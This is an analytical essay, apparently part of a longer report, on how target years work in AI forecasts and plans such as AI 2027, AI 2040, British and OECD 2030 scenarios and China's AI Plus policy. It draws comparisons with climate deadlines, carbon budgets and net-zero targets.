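AI 2027 was written to avoid sounding overconfident, but mainly about how the story ends. Lifland told AXRP that it has two endings partly because a single one might have made the authors seem too sure of the outcome. Both endings follow nearly the same calendar, so comparing them shows that the outcome is uncertain but not that the date is. A third version with AGI in 2035 would have shown that the date is uncertain too, but it would have required writing another long story, whereas adding a range of dates beside the title would have taken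 almost no work.

Lifland thinks the title *AI 2027* helped focus more attention on dates than the team had expected, and that some readers fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. But Lifland also thinks many people learned the right lesson, that AGI could come soon. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and the AI Futures Project's blog records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Nobody tried publishing a long list of probabilities instead, but it would probably have attracted less interest.

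The authors also defend dated claims by arguing, in the introduction, that concrete predictions make it possible to see years later who was right. They offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote.

Checking the scenario against events has gone better. In early 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. On "uplift" (how much AI speeds up AI research), progress was only 17% of what had been predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. By August the project put the overall pace at 70–90% of the story's.

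In November the measure that had been furthest behind the story appeared to move ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the story doesn't reach until five months later. In August, Kokotajlo's own model had given this less than a 4% chance. The figure is uncertain, because METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, and actual progress would be behind the story. METR's later estimate of 1.6 to 2.3 makes that less likely.

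Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses different evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the length of real work tasks its AI can reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the story. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR's estimate describes, and Naam's data and METR's estimate measure different things. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it still struggled with long ones. If the story had no dates, neither side could say how far events are ahead of it or behind it.

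The dispute matters less for planning than it might seem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs longer than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. By this standard, *AI 2027* is best used as one test of a plan, alongside scenarios with later dates.

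### 2040 as a target for delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes itself as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. It does not expect governments to adopt its proposal, called Plan A, but it tries to predict what would happen if they did.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have arrived the same year, according to the launch post. Under the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

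| Year | With the deal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to avoid a race | The race continues |
| 2030 | Companies develop AI more slowly, under shared limits | AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows |
| 2030–2040 | Dozens of companies catch up, and all AI research is public | Superintelligence already exists |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives | |

During the decade of delay, countries can check on one another because companies have to publish their AI research. AI keeps improving, and world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, according to a footnote. The authors want to slow one kind of progress while the economy grows far faster than it ever has. Anyone who doubts such growth will see the delay as a bigger sacrifice than the authors do, because people would give up some of AI's benefits without becoming so much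 richer in the meantime.

The authors don't know how much time is left, so they would like governments to act soon. They still set dates because, as they put it, a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. The scenario has to specify whether a treaty has been signed by 2030, and readers can't judge whether inspectors would be ready without knowing how long they have had to prepare.

They want a delay of years for several reasons. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, describe a cautious decade that gives people time to make AI reliably share human aims, spread the power it brings more widely, and keep the process reversible. The slower ending of *AI 2027* had already shown the problem with a short delay. The company gained only a few months, which wasn't enough to test its AI properly, and survived partly by luck.

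These are reasons to choose a decade over three months, but not to choose 2040 over 2037 or 2043. A ten-year delay is also longer than is usually optimal in Bostrom's model, though that model counts only people now alive.

### Waiting for a date or for proof of safety

The title AI 2040 doesn't specify what would end the delay. A treaty could prohibit superintelligence until 1 January 2040, or until developers meet certain safety conditions, with 2040 as an estimate of when they would. The second reading fits the scenario better, because AI 2040 calls for companies in several countries to move towards superintelligence "slowly and safely together" and expects safety research to fill the intervening years.

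A treaty with a fixed date of 2040 would allow developers to launch superintelligence that year even if researchers still hadn't solved the main safety problems. If researchers solved them in 2036, the treaty would make people wait four more years for no safety benefit. A treaty based on conditions avoids both problems but invites disputes over whether developers have met the conditions. One compromise would be to prohibit superintelligence until at least 2040 and require proof of safety after that. Developers then couldn't launch in 2033 by claiming they had already met the conditions.

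The date of the deal is more urgent. The scenario puts the deal in 2029, a year before AI automates AI research. Four months after publishing the scenario, its authors forecast that AI would replace human researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, a deal in 2029 would be about two years too late, even though the target of 2040 hasn't changed. In November they called for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

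A government that likes the target therefore has to count back from when AI could become dangerous, rather than from 2040. If negotiating the treaty and setting up inspections would take two years, and AI could automate research at the end of 2027, the government should have started by the end of 2025.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on Patel's podcast that his median date for full automation was 2040. That is a forecast for a world without a treaty, whereas Kokotajlo's group would like superintelligence to arrive in 2040 under one. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Despite their different forecasts, both agreed that society needs a workable plan now. Even a 20% chance of such a large change within about two years justifies preparing for it.

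Readers could easily confuse the two uses. Just three months before releasing *AI 2040*, its authors moved their AGI medians earlier. But someone who remembers that they moved their dates later after *AI 2027* might take the new title for a forecast that had slipped by thirteen years.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

The authors set fixed dates as part of a method they call scenario scrutiny. Someone tests a proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If this is hard, the proposal is probably less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects that its supporters haven't mentioned.

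One proposal might be that countries should stop training the largest AI models in 2030. To turn it into a scenario, a writer has to decide who inspects the data centres, what happens when a country turns inspectors away, and who repays the loans that companies took out to buy chips. If the story can continue only because a rival power gives up an advantage for nothing, the writer has found a weak point that someone defending the proposal in general terms may never notice.

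The authors used this approach on *AI 2027* before applying it to a whole plan. Lifland told AXRP that they spent some time looking for a happier ending that would work even if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe. They couldn't write a realistic one, because governments would have had to behave implausibly. They concluded that a longer slowdown would need an agreement between countries, and *AI 2040* is largely an attempt to describe one.

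Scrutinizing a scenario is more useful for exposing bad plans than for confirming good ones, because a convincing story is still weak evidence that a plan would work. Writers choose which obstacles to include, and a plan that succeeds in one story may fail in others. Readers may also find a story plausible because it is detailed, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true.

Selective optimism is another danger. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to undermine it when that suits them. This makes sense for advice to the American government, which has to describe what happens if the government follows it. But it leaves out the mistakes a real government would make over eleven years. The scenario does include an imperfect deal, agreed only just in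 time. A harder test would keep the treaty but have one president in the 2030s who strongly wants to leave it.

One reader of the launch post found a different gap. The reader wrote that by 2028 in the scenario, political leaders accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and of the race with China. The reader doubted this, and asked why such a government would leave the technology with private companies instead of taking them over. The United States has the legal means, and voters who dislike AI companies might reward a candidate who promised a takeover. This is a good objection, and it partly supports the method, because the reader could identify the missing step only after the others had been written out.

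Other readers, on Astral Codex Ten, asked what harm the plan would do if AI progress turned out to be slow anyway. If superintelligence wasn't going to arrive before 2045, a treaty delaying it to 2040 wouldn't delay it at all, but the controls could still hold back useful medicines and other inventions. One reader guessed that the authors would rather make this mistake than fail to prepare for a fast arrival. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much harm the controls would do and how likely slow progress is, so the forecast still matters to the plan.

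### What two cases can show about cause

We can't tell from either scenario how much difference a year in the title makes, because neither story was also released without one. Other features may explain the success of *AI 2027*, including a well-known blogger as co-author, a lead author who had publicly left OpenAI, and an ending in which nearly everyone dies. Lifland thinks Alexander's rewriting was probably a very large part of that success. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, changing the year in a short warning had little effect on what readers thought, which is another reason to doubt that the year in the title matters much.

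In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, another year-by-year scenario with a date in the title. It correctly predicted several developments, including American limits on exports of AI chips, and helped bring him to OpenAI's attention, but it had nothing like the public impact of *AI 2027*. A year in the title therefore isn't enough to make a scenario famous. But far fewer people were interested in AI in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the year in the title may still have helped *AI 2027* four years later.

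There is better evidence that the title contributed to the misreadings, because Voss and the January newspapers started their comparisons from 2027. But the website's default settings also contributed by supplying the wrong later date, and a newspaper looking for a story about a failed prediction could have found 2027 in the text itself.

Vance's interest is even harder to interpret. An official may read a scenario without changing any decision because of it, let alone because of the year in its title. With its next release, the project could test how the year affects readers by showing a random half of visitors a title without one, then asking everyone when they think AGI will arrive and how sure the authors seemed.

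## Target years in public planning: AI strategies and climate policy

Governments also attach years to their plans for AI. Britain and the OECD have written scenarios set in 2030, and China has set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. None of these scenarios or targets depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Climate policy has used fixed years for decades, so it offers more evidence of their effects.

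### Scenarios set in 2030

In 2023, the Government Office for Science drew up its first AI scenarios for 2030. It kept the same target year when it replaced them in June 2026, which shortened the horizon from seven years to four and a half. The office described outcomes in 2030 because accounts of particular AI models go out of date, but that reason would apply equally well to 2029 or 2032.

The office shows uncertainty by making the scenarios very different. In 2023 it picked five factors that were important and hard to predict, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made little sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats the effect on jobs as a sixth factor and replaces one of the scenarios.

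The experts chose the five scenarios for variety, so counting them doesn't give probabilities. In one scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but that doesn't mean this outcome has a 20% chance.

The range also has gaps at both ends. Even in the slowest scenario, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than it was in 2026. In the fastest, it starts to outperform experts at virtually everything in 2029. *AI 2027* now puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. A department could test a policy against all five British scenarios without testing it against AGI before 2028, which is about as likely as not on that estimate.

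The middle scenarios may arrive early too. They assume that progress continues at its current rate and that by 2030 AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. The office cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete half of the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It also cites a longer-run trend in which task length doubles about every seven months. AI would reach tasks that take a working month in spring 2028 on the longer-run trend, or in early 2027 at the pace of the last two years. The office warns that this measure covers well-defined tasks and is less informative about messier work. Still, a department shouldn't assume it has until 2030, even if progress stays steady.

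Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, which partly makes up for the near horizon. In Slow Burn, the slowest scenario, progress slows after 2028, but its outlook includes a warning that researchers may later find a new approach and surprise institutions. Without that warning, readers might have thought the slowdown meant the danger was over.

The office suggests three ways to use the scenarios. A team can test a policy against each scenario, ask how a sudden shock would affect the policy, or describe the future it wants in 2030 and work back to the steps it needs to take today. The last exercise turns 2030 from the setting of a scenario into a target year. Lead times then matter, because a team that needs six years for one of the steps has already missed 2030.

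Departments have used the scenarios, but it is harder to tell whether this has changed their decisions. In the office's main example, the Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three scenarios with the most advanced AI, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern such AI, not whether it would exist. The department extended these scenarios further into the future and discussed them with clinicians, regulators and other experts. This produced a tool for testing strategies, but the case study doesn't mention any strategy that the department changed.

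If the department leaves out the slow scenarios, it could miss serious flaws in a plan. Suppose it considers training fewer doctors because it expects AI to do more of their work. The plan might pass all three tests, but in the Slow Burn scenario AI replaces few health workers, so the country would be short of doctors.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, with four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects, using a scale on which 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of the abilities by 2030 and 4 on the two that involve physical work.

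The paper's introduction gives no reason for choosing 2030, but one estimate cited later would support the choice. According to that estimate, electricity shortages may begin to limit the growth of AI training around then, so progress could follow different trends before and after 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities. The technical experts they interviewed expected something like the two middle scenarios, but thought a much wider range possible and had little confidence in their own predictions. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid precise figures. But a planner deciding how much to spend on each possibility needs to know that the experts leaned towards the middle, and the label "plausible" doesn't convey this.

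Setting every scenario in the same year also hides differences in timing. As the paper points out, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop improving. Some of the experts expected slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario in a later decade. A government that looked only at 2030 would group them with the sceptics, even though these experts would want it to begin slow preparations now.

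Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. If progress had stalled then, AI in 2030 would still be doing tasks that take people hours. By late 2026, AI agents were often finishing day-long software tasks. Progress could still stall, but the low end of the range is now higher.

According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. This means other advisers have used it, but it doesn't show that a government changed a decision as a result.

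### China's targets for using AI

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set three target years in a policy called "AI Plus".

| By | Spread of new smart devices and AI agents | Broader goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% | Deep use of AI in six fields, including science, industry and government |
| 2030 | Over 90% | AI as a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | No figure | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

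A new AGI forecast would hardly affect these targets. The government wants people and companies to use AI, much of which already exists, and it can promote this through subsidies, public purchasing and training. The final year seems to come from the political calendar. The policy links 2035 to the goal of "basically realizing socialist modernization", and China's plan for becoming an education powerhouse ends in the same year.

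The State Council doesn't explain what the 70% measures, which makes the target harder to check than it looks. It could be a share of people, companies or devices. The policy's examples of new smart devices include AI-powered phones, internet-connected cars and wearables, so people replacing their old phones could account for much of the increase. Officials could then announce success in 2027 even if few people worked differently.

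The targets have led to more detailed plans. The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), dated less than eight months after the policy, cites that policy as one of its foundations. A plan for factories, published in English by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as models for others. This is more follow-up than the British case study records, probably because Chinese ministries have to carry out the cabinet's policy, while British departments can ignore a scenario. But both documents are only plans, and neither shows how close China is to 70%.

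### A twenty-year outlook and how it ended

American intelligence officials used a much longer horizon. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* series began in 1997, with a new edition every four years for the start of each presidential term. Its horizon moved from 2010 in the first edition to 2040 in the seventh, whereas the British scenarios have stayed at 2030.

In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040*, the seventh edition of its Global Trends report. The report predicted that by 2040 AI would benefit almost every aspect of life, including health care, transport, education and crop yields. It also expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, strengthen weapons, and help authoritarian governments watch their populations. A chart in the report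 included artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a note that its emergence and capability were unclear.

Little of this looks wrong today, but much of it was safe to predict. AI already helps students learn and programmers write software, so several of the benefits promised "by 2040" had begun to appear within five years. A cut-off gives only the latest date for a change, so someone who read in 2021 that AI would transform work by 2040 might easily have left the problem for the 2030s.

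The caution about AGI was normal at the time. Only a year earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2070. But the series was supposed to prepare officials for a range of possible futures, and the chapter on technology doesn't explore what would happen if AGI arrived before 2040. That scenario deserved a few pages because its effects would be very large, even if it was unlikely.

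No eighth edition has appeared. On 20 August 2025, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation under its director, Tulsi Gabbard, that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and found that it broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. The fact sheet includes no quotations from the draft, so readers can't judge the accusation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation. They said that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

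U.S. intelligence agencies still assess AI, but ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the next year. Congress requires that assessment. A twenty-year outlook is easier to abandon because few officials would notice its absence before the next budget.

### How a limit for 2100 made delay look cheap

Climate researchers use economic models to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal. For many years, they usually set the goal for 2100. For example, they might limit warming to 2°C in that year but set no limit for earlier years.

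The cheapest path often temporarily exceeded the warming limit. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50, and removing a tonne from the air in 70 years will cost $300. If the model discounts future costs by 5% a year, the $300 counts as about $10 today, so it is cheaper to emit the tonne now and remove it later. A path could reach 2.3°C of warming around 2070 and still meet the goal, as long as warming was back to 2°C by 2100. At a discount rate of 2%, the $300 counts as $75, so it is cheaper to cut emissions now.

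Emmerling and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*. Their model limited carbon dioxide emissions for the century to 1,000 billion tonnes. Total emissions exceeded this limit by 46% with a discount rate of 5%, and by 16% with a rate of 2%, before carbon removal brought the total back down.

People alive in 2070 would still live with the extra heat, and cooling the planet afterwards would not bring back extinct species. The carbon removal might also never happen, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated how quickly it would grow.

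Rogelj and colleagues (2019), in *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement temperature goal*, proposed replacing the limit on warming in 2100 with a limit on peak warming. The peak depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before they reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much as they emit. Modellers can therefore choose a maximum temperature first and decide separately whether the temperature should then stay there or fall. Removing carbon dioxide after the peak can still cool the planet, but it no longer makes up for exceeding the limit.

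A target year for AI could fail in the same way. Suppose a treaty required superintelligent systems to be safe by 2040 but set no conditions for earlier years. A company could launch an unsafe system in 2035 and promise to fix it by 2040. If such a system could do permanent harm, the treaty would have to limit the danger in every year, just as a cap on peak warming limits the temperature in every year.

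### Twelve years to save the climate

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how a limit on warming turned into a date. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. To make this measurable, many of them came to treat 2°C of warming as the threshold, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added the harder goal of 1.5°C. Researchers discovered that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. This let them convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the number of years until it runs out.

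In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the same rate. News outlets ran headlines saying that the world had twelve years to avoid a catastrophe. They treated the earliest year in the range as the only date, and a gradual change as a sudden one. Newspapers made a similar mistake with Kokotajlo's forecast when they reported a most likely year as a firm prediction.

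A deadline of this kind also depends on how much people emit. If the remaining carbon budget is 400 billion tonnes and people emit 40 billion a year, the budget will run out in ten years.

| What people do | Years until the budget runs out or emissions reach zero |
|---|---|
| Keep emitting at the same rate | 10 |
| Cut emissions steadily to zero, starting now | 20 |
| Wait five years, then cut steadily to zero | 15 |

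If governments wait to cut emissions, they have only 10 years to make the cuts instead of 20. "Ten years left" is a fair description of the carbon budget, but it describes the danger poorly, because nothing special happens in year 10 and every year of delay makes the cuts harder.

Asayama and colleagues worry that politicians facing a deadline will look for ways to extend it. They could, for example, redefine the carbon budget to allow a temporary overshoot, or turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This wouldn't reduce emissions, so people would have to keep doing it until they had removed the carbon. Some governments might use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures. Even well-meaning ones might focus on hitting a number and overlook whether their policies were fair.

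Their most serious worry is that people will stop trusting climate scientists when a deadline passes without disaster. At least one prominent deadline has passed. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations climate negotiations, and her colleagues warned in *Three years to safeguard our climate* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable unless global emissions started falling by 2020. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic, but by 2022 they were above their 2019 level. Campaigners continued their work with 2030 as the new deadline.

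The warning was reasonable, since the delay did make 1.5°C much harder to achieve. But anyone who took 2020 literally could have concluded afterwards that the experts had exaggerated, or that it was too late to act. Both conclusions are wrong, because each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted still reduces warming.

Asayama and colleagues go too far when they call deadline rhetoric ineffectual. By their own account, the headlines about twelve years helped prompt school strikes around the world, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They give no figures for how many people the same message put off. They are more convincing when they advise the IPCC to publicly correct the claim that there is a scientific deadline of twelve years, even if activists accuse it of taking sides.

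### Whether net-zero years change anything

A government's promise to reach net zero by 2050 is a target, so the arguments about it differ from those about a forecast. Officials need a date from which they can work backwards, and they can use 2050 without believing that disaster begins then.

Britain's experience is encouraging. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target for 2050 and required governments to fix five-year limits on emissions about twelve years in advance. In June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report, parliament changed the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The target explains only part of the fall, because emissions were already falling before 2008 and much of the later reduction came from closing coal power stations.

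Target years can also give courts something to enforce. Germany's 2019 climate law aimed for net zero by 2050 but set yearly limits only up to 2030. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled the law partly unconstitutional because reaching net zero could require drastic cuts after 2030, which would restrict younger people's freedom. The government then brought the net-zero target forward to 2045 and tightened the target for 2030.

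Climate laws appear to reduce emissions. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and found that each new law lowered a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. Most of those laws came before net-zero targets were common, and many had no distant target year, so the study is good evidence for passing climate laws but only indirect evidence for including a target year such as 2050.

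Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 and found that 9% missed their targets and another 31% stopped mentioning them. The press covered only three of the failures, and the companies that failed suffered no significant fall in their share prices or environmental ratings. But press coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target for a fixed year, with almost no consequences if it missed it.

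About 60% of the companies met their targets, but some may have chosen targets they expected to meet anyway. Comparing these companies with similar ones that set no target would help show how much difference the targets made.

The contrast between governments and companies suggests that a target year is more effective when someone checks progress before it arrives. An independent committee reports on whether Britain is meeting its five-year emissions limits, and a minister who misses one may still be in politics to answer for it, while nobody now in office is likely to answer for missing the 2050 target. An AI target for 2040 would need similar interim deadlines, such as a date for passing the law that lets inspectors into data centres.

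### What climate policy can measure and AI policy cannot

The dates in both fields depend partly on what people decide. Cutting emissions postpones the exhaustion of a carbon budget, and slowing AI development would postpone AGI. If people act on a warning, the named year may pass without the event, and critics may then say the warning was wrong.

The comparison between climate and AI fails when planners try to work out how much time is left. Climate scientists can measure total emissions and estimate the warming that results. They disagree about the size of the remaining carbon budget, but agree that it represents how much more can be emitted before warming passes a chosen limit. Nobody has found a similar quantity for AI that brings a known danger once it reaches a known level.

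Computing power is the obvious candidate because inspectors could measure it, but the same amount produces more capable AI systems as researchers find better methods. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer keeping to a computing limit set in 2026 could by 2031 train a system that would have required about 180 times the limit in 2026. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whichever year people emit it.

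Measures of ability have other problems. METR's task lengths come mostly from software work. The OECD still calls its nine scales a trial version, and a score of 4 for creativity doesn't correspond to any particular risk. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, partly because it has no precise, agreed definition and partly because AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived. The makers of a countdown clock for AI therefore couldn't define its endpoint or measure how fast it was approaching.

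Partial compliance also helps more with climate change than with superintelligence. Warming depends on the world's total emissions, so if countries responsible for 95% of them keep their promises, they prevent most of the harm. A country that misses its net-zero year by five years can still make up for some of the damage by cutting faster afterwards. But a treaty against superintelligence could fail completely if a single developer broke it, for example by building an uncontrollable system in 2035 while all the others waited until 2040.
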